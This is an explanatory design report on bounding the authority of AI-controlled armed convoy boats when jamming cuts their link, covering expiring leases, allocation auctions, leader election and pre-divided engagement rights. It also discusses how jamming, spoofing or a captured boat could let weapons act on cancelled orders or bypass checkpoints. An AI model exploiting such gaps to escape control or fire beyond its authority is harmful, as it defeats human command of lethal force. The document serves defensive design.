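All of this is still a design. *Law at the Speed of AI* calls its guarantees "design claims" that need a formal specification and an explicit list of threats. It has yet to specify, among other things, how a checking component should behave when it cannot reach the central system, as is the case for the convoy's boats. Simulations of the wider architecture are under way, but their results are still to come.

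Shajari numbers each version of an agent's authority and calls the number an epoch. Every approved action carries the epoch in which it was approved, and a gateway refuses the action if the authority has since changed. A gateway that loses contact may use a stored copy of the current epoch until the copy reaches a set age. After that, it must refuse the action or get a new approval online. A boat with no link can't get a new approval, so the maximum age limits how long it can act, like the length of a lease.

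Shajari tested part of this in a prototype that trades shares through a simulated broker. An action approved in epoch 1 reached the gateway after the authority had moved to epoch 2, and the gateway rejected it before it reached the broker. Comparing the two epoch numbers took about 0.08 millionths of a second, so the check should not slow a boat down. But the gateway in the test had the current epoch number. The boats have not received the commander's cancellation, so they would compare the old number with itself and approve the action. Shajari did not test the rule for stored copies, signed permissions or gateways spread across a network.

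Another test may be more useful for a cut-off boat. When market conditions moved outside those in which the trading agent had been evaluated, the prototype cut the agent's authority from placing live orders of up to $10,000 to proposing practice orders of up to $1,000. It restored the authority when conditions returned to normal, and it made both changes without anyone sending an order. A boat could do the same with conditions it can sense, which would not include a ceasefire. For example, it could give up permission to fire when fog cuts visibility below the level at which testers evaluated its recognition software.

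### How fallbacks fail

On August 2, 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight in southern Maryland. It was supposed to return to its airfield if this happened, but it flew about 23 miles towards Washington and entered the restricted airspace around the capital before operators regained control and brought it back. The Navy blamed a software fault that kept it from following its lost-link procedure. Such fallback procedures seldom run in normal operation, so an error in one can go unnoticed until the link fails. An error in the code that ends a lease could go unnoticed for the same reason.

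Sixteen months later, Iran displayed a nearly intact American RQ-170, a stealthy reconnaissance drone. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had jammed the drone's communications to force it onto autopilot, then fed it false satellite positions (spoofing) so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction. Outside experts doubted the Iranian account, partly because military satellite navigation uses encrypted signals and such a drone would normally have other ways to navigate.

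Nobody has publicly settled what happened. In 2012 a University of Texas team misled a small helicopter drone with forged satellite signals, but that drone used the unencrypted civilian signal. The Iranian account is still a useful test case because a boat that returns home when its link fails could go to the wrong place if its position estimate is wrong. The boat should compare its satellite position with the position it calculates from its own speed and heading, and treat the satellite position as unreliable if the two disagree.

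Whatever the fallback is, an enemy who can jam the link can choose when it starts. If the boats disarm as soon as they lose contact, a few seconds of jamming leaves the convoy with an escort that can't shoot. With a 10-minute lease, the enemy has to jam for ten minutes first. A 30-minute lease is riskier for the enemy, because a jammer gives away its position while it transmits and the convoy's side has longer to find and destroy it. Commanders should keep the length secret and vary it, since an enemy could learn a fixed one by jamming a few convoys and watching what the boats do.

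The enemy can also time its jamming to keep the boats armed. If it knows a ceasefire will start at minute 25 and wants the boats to break it, it can let every renewal through until minute 24 and then start jamming. A 30-minute lease renewed at minute 24 lasts until minute 54, so the boats stay armed for 29 minutes of the ceasefire. When setting the lease length, the commander should therefore assume that the boats may act on a cancelled order for almost that long.

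## Dividing tasks inside a cut-off group

A lease sets what the boats may do and for how long, but not which boat does what. At minute 10, the jamming leaves five boats, three from State A and two from State B, with an escort plan written for twelve. They can still reach each other, so they can divide up the patrol sectors around the merchant ships. If they do this badly, two boats may watch the same sector while another sector goes unwatched. Mistakes in dividing targets are more serious, because two boats that fire at the same craft use up two of the six engagements.

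The group can hold an auction, follow a fixed plan or elect one boat to decide for the rest.

| Method | What it needs from the network | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Auction | Several rounds of messages, which neighbours can pass on | Lost messages leave a task with two owners or none |
| Fixed plan | Nothing at the time, if every boat starts from the same data | Boats with different data carry out different plans |
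| Elected leader | Two-way contact between the leader and the other boats | Nobody assigns new work during an election; a faulty leader misdirects everyone |

These methods select which boat acts, but they give the group no authority beyond the commander's order. A boat should therefore check a target against the order's limits before it offers to attack, and again before it fires. An elected boat may coordinate the group but not command it, because the 2026 White House memorandum reserves the chain of command for individuals.

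### How an auction works

The standard auction method is the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, designed for fleets of autonomous vehicles. It repeats three steps until nothing changes:

1. **Bid.** Each boat builds a list of sectors, called a bundle. It keeps adding the sector that would raise its own score most, as long as its bid beats the highest bid it knows of.
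2. **Exchange.** Each boat sends its neighbours the highest bid it knows of for every sector, and who made it.
3. **Drop.** A boat that learns of a higher bid gives up that sector. It also gives up every sector it added afterwards, because it scored those on the assumption that it would hold the lost one.

Suppose the cut-off group consists of boats A1, A2, A3, B1 and B2, all within radio range of each other, and has five sectors to patrol. Each boat scores the sectors out of 100 for distance, fuel and sensors. A boat can take two sectors, but the second counts for half because the boat has to split its time.

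| Boat | Sector 1 | Sector 2 | Sector 3 | Sector 4 | Sector 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 90 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| A2 | 85 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| A3 | 40 | 60 | 85 | 50 | 30 |
| B1 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 80 | 40 |
| B2 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 70 | 60 |

The auction then runs as follows.

| Boat | Bids in round 1 | Sectors kept | New bids in round 2 | Sectors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 90 for sector 1, 40 for sector 2 | 1 and 2 | None | 1 |
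| A2 | 85 for sector 1, 25 for sector 2 | None | 50 for sector 2 | 2 |
| A3 | 85 for sector 3, 30 for sector 2 | 3 | None | 3 |
| B1 | 80 for sector 4, 35 for sector 3 | 4 | None | 4 |
| B2 | 70 for sector 4, 30 for sector 5 | None | 60 for sector 5 | 5 |

B2 makes the highest bid for sector 5 in round 1 but has to drop it after losing sector 4. It bids for sector 5 again in round 2, this time at the full score. A third round changes nothing, so the auction ends with one boat in each sector and a total score of 365. Swapping A1 and A2 would have raised the total to 390. The auction doesn't produce this assignment because A1 takes its best sector without considering the effect on A2's score.

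Choi and colleagues prove that the boats will reach an assignment without conflicts, and that its score will be at least half of the best possible, which is 195 here. The proof requires that holding one sector never makes another more valuable to a boat. Scores based on travel can break this condition, since a boat already heading for sector 1 may need little extra travel to reach sector 2. The guarantee on the score also assumes that the boats' information is accurate.

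*Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025) limits the number of rounds in the auction to the number of tasks the group can assign multiplied by the network's diameter, which is the most hops a message needs between any two members. Five boats assigning five tasks need at most 5 rounds if they are all in range of each other. If they are in a line and each can reach only its neighbours, the diameter is 4 and the limit is 20. The limit holds only if the boats exchange messages in step and the network stays connected and does not change, which nobody can guarantee during jamming.

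These messages use bandwidth and give away positions. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) reports that CBBA's messages can become a bottleneck on a limited network, while the event-driven version needs fewer broadcasts and keeps the same limit on rounds. Bidding for clusters of nearby tasks can also help. In the simulations in *Grouping Auction-Consensus Algorithm for Decentralized Task Allocation in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), this method came 13 to 16 percentage points closer to the best possible result than CBBA and took fewer rounds.

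Researchers have applied the same family of auctions to weapons. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) builds on a single-task version and allows only one weapon per target. *Decentralized task allocation for heterogeneous teams with cooperation constraints* adds requirements from rules of engagement, and the group drops any task for which it cannot meet them. A commander could use this to require one boat to keep watching a target while another attacks it.

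### When messages or members disappear

Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, tested how lost messages affect these methods. In one test, four simulated robots had to divide ten targets before moving. A version of CBBA that does not require the robots to synchronize produced a complete and stable division in 98 of 100 trials with perfect communications, but in 9 of 100 when the network lost half the messages.

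A fixed rule succeeded in all 100 trials at the same level of loss. Each robot solved the same assignment problem independently, so all reached the same answer. The trials somewhat favored this rule because every robot started with identical data and did not need to send anything. Another method, in which robots predict their teammates' choices and then check them, also succeeded every time.

For the convoy, a rule is more practical than a stored plan for each possible group, because twelve boats can form 4,095 groups. The simplest rule is to list the boats present in order and give the first sector to the first boat, the second to the second, and so on. But if A2 wrongly records A1 as sunk, A2 moves to sector 1, where A1 is still on patrol, and leaves sector 2 empty.

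Stale data also caused problems once Lott and Honary's robots were moving, because a robot that missed a report of a completed visit could go to the same target again. Across the degraded conditions, the fixed rule wasted an average of 1.7 visits per ten-target mission, compared with about 1.35 for the best methods. A wasted visit uses up fuel on patrol and could use up an engagement in an attack.

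A boat that sinks causes a different problem because it cannot withdraw its bids. Horaira (2026), in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, studied this with 34 simulated drones that each had to claim one position in a picture they were forming. A claim faded unless its holder kept refreshing it. In the hardest setting, the network lost half the messages, radios reached only ten times a drone's radius, and drones could see only part of the picture.

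| Method | Success, hard setting | Success, hardest setting |
|---|---|---|
| CBBA-style, claims never expire | 84% | 5% |
| CBBA-style, claims expire | 100% | 89% |
| CBBA-style, claims expire, tuned settings | 100% | 99% |
| Horaira's own method, tuned settings | 100% | 98% |

Horaira then destroyed half the swarm at normal difficulty without notifying the survivors. With either tuned method, the survivors restored 90 per cent of the most important positions in 96 per cent of runs. Horaira's method took a median of 186 time steps and the CBBA-style method took 128, while a central planner with complete information took 27. For about 79 of the 186 steps, the survivors were waiting for the destroyed drones' claims to fade.

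Faster expiry would shorten the wait, but the swarm would then treat more working drones as dead. With the shortest radio range and 80 per cent of messages lost, silence was no longer evidence that a drone was gone. Under those conditions, the method in which claims never expired succeeded in 97 per cent of runs, compared with 7 per cent for the tuned CBBA-style method with expiry.

The convoy's boats should therefore use different expiry times for different tasks. A claim on a patrol sector can lapse quickly, because the worst result is two boats in one place. A claim on a target should outlast the attack, or a second boat may fire at a craft the first is already engaging.

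### Electing a leader

A leader can divide the tasks with fewer messages. Each boat reports its position and condition, and the leader sends back a task. The difficulty is choosing a new leader when the old one disappears.

*In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) introduced Raft, which lets a set of servers elect a leader and keep identical logs. The leader sends a regular signal called a heartbeat. A server that receives no heartbeat for a set time becomes a candidate, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. Each election begins a numbered term, and each server votes only once per term, so two candidates cannot both win a majority. If the vote splits, that term has no leader and the servers hold another election.

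Terms also deal with a leader that drops out and comes back. According to the lecture slides *The Raft Consensus Algorithm* (2016), members reject requests with an old term number, and a leader that receives a higher one steps down.

In Raft, electing a leader takes votes from a majority of the whole membership. With twelve boats that means seven votes, so the group of seven can elect a leader if every boat votes for the same candidate, and the group of five cannot. The designer could let the group of five elect its own leader with three votes by counting only its own boats. This is harmless for patrol sectors, since the two leaders direct different boats, but it would be dangerous for the shared limit of six engagements, where the stricter majority keeps the two groups from drawing on the same limit separately.

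*SwarmRaft* (Dev, Madhwal and colleagues, 2025) uses an elected leader to detect false positions from satellite navigation. Every drone sends the leader its position and its measured distance to each of the others. For each pair, the leader compares the measured distance with the distance between the two reported positions. It adds one point to a drone's total for each match and subtracts one for each mismatch. A drone with a negative total gets a new position, calculated from its distances to trusted neighbours.

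Suppose an enemy gives two of five boats false positions that match no boat's measurements. Each of the other three boats gets two matches and two mismatches, so its total is zero and it passes. Each boat with a false position gets four mismatches and fails. If three boats have false positions, each of the other two gets one match and three mismatches, so it fails too. In general the method needs at least 2*f* + 1 drones to correct *f* false positions. In simulations with the smallest permitted swarm for each *f*, the average error after correction fell from about 19 metres to 0.28 metres as the swarms grew.

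Even 19 metres would be well within the 100 metres the convoy order allows. But Dev and colleagues assume that every drone can reach every other on time, that all starting positions are correct and that only sensors fail, never the computers. The leader would also miss a forged satellite signal that shifted all five boats' positions by the same 500 metres, because the distances between them would stay the same. At least one boat therefore needs a source of position that does not rely on satellites.

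### False reports from members

Neither CBBA nor Raft protects a group against a member that sends false messages. A captured boat could bid the maximum of 100 for every sector, win most of them and patrol none. The other boats can catch obviously false bids by checking each bid against the bidder's position on their own radar.

A member that tells different boats different things is harder to deal with. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proved that with unsigned messages, a group can be sure of agreeing only if more than two-thirds of its members are honest, so it needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* false ones.

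Teaching notes from Imperial College London show why a group of three cannot cope with one false member. Suppose a leader must order two boats, A2 and B1, to turn the same way. A2 receives "north" from the leader, but B1 reports that the leader told it "south". A2 cannot tell whether B1 is misreporting or the leader sent two different orders, because it receives the same messages in both cases. If both boats always follow the leader, a false leader can send them in opposite directions. If A2 follows B1's report instead, a false B1 can make it disobey an honest leader. A fourth member allows the others to outvote the false one. The argument about three members also applies to larger groups if each third of the group is treated as one member.

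By this formula, the group of five can tolerate one false member and the group of seven can tolerate two. State B supplies two boats to each group. If a single software fault makes both of them send false reports, only the group of seven can still be sure of agreeing. The proof that 3*f* + 1 members are enough also assumes that every message arrives, so a designer should count a boat silenced by jamming as one of the false members the group can tolerate.

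If every boat signs its own messages, as the commander does with orders, B1 cannot invent an instruction from the leader. If the leader signs two different orders, A2 and B1 can show them to each other and switch to a default they agreed beforehand. Lamport and colleagues proved that signatures make agreement possible with any number of false members, as long as nobody can forge a signature and messages still get through.

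The boats can still agree on a false report, because a captured boat can sign an invented track with its own valid key. To outvote *f* false observers, the group needs at least *f* + 1 honest ones that can see the object themselves. Only two of the five boats might be close enough to see a given craft, which is too few to settle a disagreement. Even a clear majority is weak evidence if all the boats run the same recognition software, because they could all make the same mistake.

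### What CODE and Golden Horde demonstrated

Two American programmes have tried group coordination in flight. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran one of them, Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), which put new software on existing uncrewed aircraft. DARPA's *CODE* describes a design in which the aircraft propose joint actions and one human supervisor approves or rejects them, within established rules of engagement.

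Without a link, the supervisor cannot approve anything. In a three-week test series in Arizona, up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft searched for and engaged simulated targets while communications and satellite navigation were down for long periods. According to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), the aircraft "retained mission plan intent" and carried on without live direction. The supervisor's approval therefore applied to a plan and was given in advance.

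The final demonstration, in February 2019, used six real aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones over four runs. According to DARPA (2019), an aircraft that lost its link would previously have returned to its last programmed mission, whereas CODE aircraft could share information and adapt together. The real aircraft had about a tenth of the speed and performance of those meant to receive the software. The tests show that such coordination can work, but DARPA published no success rates to show how often it does.

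In a December 15, 2020 test of Golden Horde, a US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) program, an F-16 released two Small Diameter Bombs modified to communicate with each other. AFRL reports that the bombs detected a jammer, applied preloaded rules of engagement and determined that it was not the most important target. They then worked together to identify the two highest-priority targets, but hit neither. The wrong software had been loaded, so the new target locations never reached the navigation system and the bombs struck a fail-safe point instead. Scott called the test a partial success in *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration*.

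Engineers corrected the software and checked it in simulations that included the real hardware. AFRL (2021) reports that in February 2021 four bombs identified a target that appeared during the flight, divided several targets among themselves and struck them at coordinated times. In the last test, that May, a ground station sent six bombs a new high-priority target in flight (AFRL 2021). The group could therefore accept a changed order as long as the link worked.

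People limit what the weapons can do through "plays", which are approved group behaviours that the weapons may start only under stated conditions. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force F-16 Released Collaborative Small Diameter Bombs* says that the weapons can choose only from these plays and cannot break the rules of engagement. AFRL therefore calls the weapons semi-autonomous. Under the Pentagon's directive, however, that label depends on who selects the targets, and a list of approved plays does not determine who does.

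Ensuring that the weapons cannot break their rules also depends on loading the right software. In December 2020, loading the wrong software did no harm because a person had chosen a safe default point for the bombs to hit. A boat carrying last month's order could do worse, because it would enforce the wrong limits. The boats should compare digital fingerprints of their software and orders before the convoy sails and again whenever a cut-off group forms. States A and B may run different software, so each boat needs a list of the approved versions. A boat that fails the comparison can still patrol, but it should not bid for targets.

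## Preventing separated groups from using one authorisation twice

The commander's limit of six engagements applies to the whole force, but after minute 10 each cut-off group has only its own counter. If no boat has fired yet, both counters show six left, so the groups can carry out twelve engagements between them.

If the force has used *k* engagements when it splits into *g* groups, the total can reach *k* + *g* × (6 − *k*). The worst case is eleven if the force used one engagement before the jamming and splits into two groups, and eighteen if it used none and splits into three.

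Comparing the counters afterwards may not reveal the excess engagements, because both counters read zero and zero is a valid value for the merged count. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, describe the same problem in budgets that several AI agents share. A reviewer therefore has to count the engagements in the logs rather than rely on the final count.

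### The CAP theorem

Better software cannot remove the problem entirely. Eric Brewer, a computer scientist at Berkeley, conjectured this in 2000 for web services, and Gilbert and Lynch, in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved it in 2002. The result is known as the CAP theorem, after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. It applies to machines that share a piece of data, and its terms have strict meanings:

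- Consistency means that the system answers as if one machine handled every request, one at a time.
- Availability means that every request to a working machine eventually gets an answer.
- Partition tolerance means that the other guarantees survive even if the network loses any number of messages.

No system can provide all of these. Gilbert and Lynch prove this by dividing the machines into two groups and assuming that every message between them is lost. Suppose the group of seven records an engagement, so the correct count falls from six to five. A boat in the group of five then requests the count. Availability requires an answer, but the group has received the same messages as if nobody had fired, so it has to answer six, which is wrong. It can avoid a wrong answer only by waiting, possibly until minute 50.

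Under the theorem, the designer must choose between waiting and risking a contradiction, but only while a split lasts. The popular summary, "choose two of three", is misleading because the designer can't choose whether an enemy jams the link. Fielding, Demazure and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributed Computing Framework for Satellite Swarms*, treat splits as unavoidable and choose availability. Their test system shares a catalogue of objects in orbit, and a slightly outdated entry there probably does little harm, but an outdated engagement count could do a great deal.

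Clocks do not help much either. Gilbert and Lynch prove that the theorem still holds when every machine has one. With a clock, a boat can detect that a reply is overdue, and both groups can end their leases at the same minute. But neither group can tell from the time how many engagements the other has used.

Zhu and Wang prove a version that fits the convoy more closely. Suppose one engagement remains, and any group under attack may use it. If an enemy attacks only the group of seven or only the group of five, the attacked group fires. If both are attacked, each has the same information as if it alone were attacked, so both fire and the total number of engagements reaches seven. Deciding at random doesn't guarantee safety, since both groups may choose to fire.

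The solution is to decide in advance which group may carry out the last authorised engagement. Hellerstein (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Complete CALM*, from a more general theory that implies the CAP theorem. Machines can avoid conflicting choices by communicating before one of them chooses, or by letting only one of them ever make the choice. Jamming prevents this communication, so the convoy needs rules that assign each choice to a single group.

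### Planning for a split

Brewer later recommended that designers make the machines detect a split, switch to a mode that restricts some actions, and repair any damage when the network returns. In practice, a machine detects a split when it receives no reply within a set time, so one group may switch modes before the other.

The designer makes a table of every action against every rule and marks each action that could break a rule during a split. The designer then forbids, delays or modifies the marked actions and leaves the rest unrestricted.

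Brewer's example is a cash machine that loses contact with the bank. It keeps offering deposits and balance checks, which can't break the bank's rule that no account may fall below zero. Withdrawals could break the rule, but refusing them all would lose the bank business, so the machine allows them up to a limit, say $200. If the account turns out to be overdrawn, the bank charges a fee and expects repayment.

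The convoy can limit engagements as a bank limits withdrawals, but it cannot recover an excess afterwards as a bank can, because nobody can reverse a sinking. A separate limit for each machine also doesn't cap the total, so a customer who visits five disconnected cash machines could withdraw $1,000. Similarly, a limit of three engagements per group keeps the force within six only if there are no more than two groups. If jamming splits the force into four groups, the same limit allows twelve engagements. The convoy therefore needs group limits that add up to six however the force divides.

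### Letting only a majority act

One solution is to require a quorum, the minimum number of members that must agree before a group may act. With a majority quorum, a group may use force only if at least seven of the twelve boats can confer and agree on the count.

Two separate groups can't both contain seven of the twelve boats, and any two sets of seven share at least two boats. If the seven boats in a quorum record each engagement before anyone fires, at least two boats in every later quorum will have that record. The group of seven can therefore use whatever remains of the six engagements without exceeding the limit.

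The group of five can't use any of the authorisations, so it can block and jam but may not fire, even if the whole attack comes from its side. If the force splits six and six, neither half has a majority and both must stop firing. Gilbert and Lynch note that quorum-based databases likewise stop answering under some patterns of failure.

The group of seven also loses its majority if one of its boats sinks or falls silent, because six is only half of the original twelve. An enemy who knew the rule could disarm the whole escort by sinking one boat at the right moment. Giving a thirteenth vote to an officer aboard a merchant ship would help, because six boats that can reach the officer would have seven votes out of thirteen.

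### Dividing the engagements beforehand

The commander can instead divide the six engagements among the boats before they sail. Database designers call this escrow, and *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types (CRDTs)* (2018) credits it to O'Neil's 1986 work. Balegas, Serra and colleagues used it in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) to build a bounded counter, a shared number that many sites can change but that never passes a fixed limit.

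In their example, a counter starts at 40 and must not fall below 10. That leaves 30 rights, each allowing one subtraction, and three sites receive ten each. As long as no site uses more than its share, the counter stays within the limit and the sites don't need to consult each other. The method also works for an upper limit, with each right allowing one addition.

Balegas and colleagues tested the bounded counter across three Amazon data centres, with a starting value of 6,000. It never passed its limit. An ordinary counter did, even though each user checked it before subtracting, and the excess grew with the number of users.

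In the convoy, each right permits one engagement. The rights have to be assigned to individual boats, because nobody knows in advance which groups the jamming will create. Suppose six boats carry one right each, and four of them end up in the group of seven and two in the group of five. The group of seven can then carry out four engagements, and the group of five can carry out two. The total would still be six if the boats were split differently.

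If the commander picked the six boats at random, a group of five would hold two or three rights about 76 per cent of the time and would hold none less than 1 per cent of the time. But jamming tends to cut off boats that are close together, so the commander should spread the rights around the convoy.

Boats that can still reach each other may pass rights between them. Each boat calculates what it holds as

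rights issued to it + rights received − rights given away − rights used.

The giver subtracts a right before sending it, so a lost message makes the right unavailable but cannot duplicate it. A boat may hold more rights than its own records show, but never fewer. State B's national caveat, a limit on how its forces may be used, could restrict which rights its boats accept.

*Just-Right Consistency* (2018) applies a bounded counter to a health system's budget, where incoming payments create new rights to spend. In the convoy, only the commander should be able to create rights. While the link works, the commander can also move rights to the side where an attack looks likely.

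Escrow may leave one group with unused rights that another group needs but cannot get. The table shows how many engagements each method permits, assuming one engagement per attack craft.

| Method | Two craft approach the seven, three approach the five | Six craft approach each group | The force splits six and six, and six craft approach each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group keeps its own count | 5 | 12 | 12 |
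| Majority rule | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Rights divided beforehand (four and two in the first two cases) | 4 | 6 | 6 |

In the first case, the commander's limit would have allowed all five engagements. The majority rule prevents the boats from firing at three attackers, while escrow prevents them from firing at one. Escrow is therefore better for the convoy's engagements. A majority rule suits decisions that can wait, such as removing a sunk boat from the membership list.

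### When a boat with a right falls silent

Suppose A1 reports that it is starting an attack and then goes silent. Its group might conclude that A1 has sunk and give A1's right to A2. If A1 then completes its attack and A2 makes another, the group has used one right twice.

Zhu and Wang show that a group cannot safely reuse a right however long it waits, because from outside, an attack that never happened looks the same as one whose report is late. The group must treat the right as used until it has proof that the attack did not happen and cannot happen later. A boat should also record that it is using a right before it fires. If it then breaks down before firing, the force loses one engagement, whereas if it fired first and broke down before recording, the engagement might never be counted.

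The commander has to be equally cautious. Suppose only the group of seven regains its link at minute 50, and it reports three engagements. The group of five started with two rights and is still silent, so the commander has to count both as used. That leaves one of the six engagements available, even if the five boats have not fired.

### Which rules hold without conferring

Some rules don't need this machinery. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) presents a test called invariant confluence. An invariant is a rule that must always hold. In the test, two groups start with the same records and act separately, each obeying the rule as far as its own records show. The rule passes for those actions if merging the groups' records can never break it.

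Bailis and colleagues prove that if a rule passes the test, the groups can keep acting without conferring, obey the rule and still merge their records later. They also prove that if the rule fails, no software can guarantee all three. To show that a rule fails, a reviewer needs to find only one pair of valid records that break it when merged.

| Rule for the convoy | Records that are valid apart but not together | Does it pass? | Change that would make it pass |
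|---|---|---|---|
| At most six engagements in total | Each group makes four, for a total of eight | No | Divide the six beforehand |
| No boat enters a forbidden zone | None | Yes | None needed |
| At most one engagement per target | Both groups attack the same craft | No | Assign each target to one boat |
| At least one boat stays beside the lead merchant ship | Each group withdraws its own boat and counts on the other's | No | Name the boat that must stay |

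The forbidden-zone rule passes the test because merging two logs cannot create a record that was in neither of them. This assumes that the zone does not change and that the boats know their positions.

The target rule resembles an example from Bailis and colleagues about assigning staff numbers. Two offices that cannot confer might give number 5 to both Stan and Mary. If each office has its own range of numbers, both can keep hiring without issuing the same number twice. The commander can likewise assign each of the four craft selected by minute 10 to a particular boat, and whichever group contains that boat may attack that craft.

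The test, like any monitor, covers only written rules. If nobody thought to require a boat to stay beside the lead merchant ship, both groups could leave that ship and still pass every check.

### Dividing the area

A craft that appears after the split has no track number that both groups share, so the boats cannot assign it by number, but they can assign it by position. Before sailing, the commander divides the marked area into zones and assigns each zone to one boat. After a split, only the group that contains the boat assigned to a zone may attack there.

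This reduces double attacks but does not limit the total number of engagements, since each group could still make six in its own zones. The commander therefore has to combine it with divided rights. A zone also loses its armed cover if its owner sinks, unless the commander has named a successor and the successor can confirm the loss.

Boundaries need a margin because the groups may disagree about where a craft is. Suppose each group's estimate can be wrong by up to 100 metres. If each group attacks only craft that it places more than 100 metres inside its own zone, the two groups cannot both claim the same craft at the same moment. This leaves a strip 200 metres wide where neither may start an attack. A craft at 40 knots crosses the strip in about ten seconds.

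The craft may still cross the boundary during an attack. In a one-minute engagement it can travel about 1,200 metres, and the other group may then attack it too. The second attack uses one of that group's own rights, so the force wastes an engagement but still carries out no more than six engagements.

### Mistakes within the limit

Keeping the force to six engagements limits how many mistakes it can make. If each target is identified with 95 per cent confidence and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong target is about 26 per cent over six engagements and about 46 per cent over twelve.

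Staying within the limit does not make any particular attack lawful. Six attacks on six fishing boats would satisfy the total limit, the zones and the rule of one engagement per target. An armed boat that holds a right to attack still needs a valid lease and must check every condition of the order before each attack.

The limit also holds only if boats cannot fire without using a right. Zhu and Wang assume that every action passes through a checkpoint that the AI cannot bypass, and they do not address what happens if an enemy takes over the checkpoint. A captured boat could keep firing without using rights until it ran out of ammunition. The commander can reduce that damage by loading less ammunition, though a boat might then run out while its group still has rights to use.

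## Working with allies whose rules differ

The scheme for dividing the six engagements treated the twelve boats as interchangeable, but four of them belong to State B, which forbids its boats to use force without approval from one of its own officers. State B's officer is on the commander's ship, and neither cut-off group can contact the ship between minutes 10 and 50. The commander therefore gives all six engagement rights to State A, one each to six of its eight boats. After the split, four of those six boats are in the group of seven and two are in the group of five. State B's boats may still sense, report and manoeuvre.

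### What a state keeps when it lends its forces

A state that joins a coalition usually keeps full command, which is complete authority over its own forces. It gives the coalition's commander operational control, a narrower power to direct those forces in particular missions. It may also attach national caveats and keep its own rules of engagement, the orders that define when its forces may use force.

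*Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations* (Goddard, 2017) explains that states usually keep the power to veto particular activities or to withdraw. One legal reason is that a state generally answers for what its forces do, even when they exceed their orders. In *Jaloud v. Netherlands* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights held the Netherlands answerable for its troops in Iraq, although a British headquarters had operational control of them. The Dutch had kept full command, discipline and their own rules on the use of force. State B would likewise probably have to answer for a wrongful attack by one of its boats, even if State A's commander had ordered it.

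Software can follow some caveats without a link. Defense One's *Civilian Protections Are Only as Strong as the Weakest Link* (2019) recounts that during NATO's Kosovo campaign, Canada declared that it would strike certain targets only at night to reduce the risk to civilians. A boat's software could apply that rule with a clock and a list of targets. State B's caveat is harder to follow without a link because it depends on a person.

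Air forces use red card holders to apply each ally's own rules to strikes. *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Andersen, 2019) reports that when a US headquarters assigns a target to an ally's jet, the ally's red card team must approve the strike first. According to Utrecht University, the team considers whether it is allowed to strike, whether it wants to and whether it has the means. An AI-controlled boat that has lost communications can check the means and some of the legal limits, but it can't know whether its government still wants the strike.

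When the link fails, a boat that needs the officer's approval to fire cannot fire, but a boat that may fire unless the officer vetoes it still can. People may not notice this difference while the link works, because the officer answers every request. According to *AJP-01*, NATO's main doctrine publication, some partners in an operation have a vote and others a veto. For each veto, the designer should ask the state concerned what its boats must do if they hear nothing.

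The states also have to agree on whether an approval remains valid after the link fails. State B's officer could approve attacks on the four selected craft before minute 10, and a looser caveat might let State B's boats carry them out later. But in this example, the approval lapses when the link fails.

### The Tornado shot down in March 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet over Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator as they returned from a mission over Iraq. The fullest public account is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry.

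The battery's crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The system sent an identification request and got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

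The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even without an identification reply.

Two identification methods failed. The first, Mode 4, used an encrypted code. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the Tornado's had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had tested it successfully before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any request during the mission. The second method, Mode 1, used an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft shared, but nobody had loaded the codes into the battery's equipment. The board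 believed the poor communications links might have made the codes harder to obtain.

The classification criteria were also too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the board thought they should have matched the known Iraqi threat much more closely. It found the rules of engagement too weak to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

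The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance throughout the war. The panel found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that air defence systems shared far less data than people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The battery's operating procedure was largely automatic, which suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

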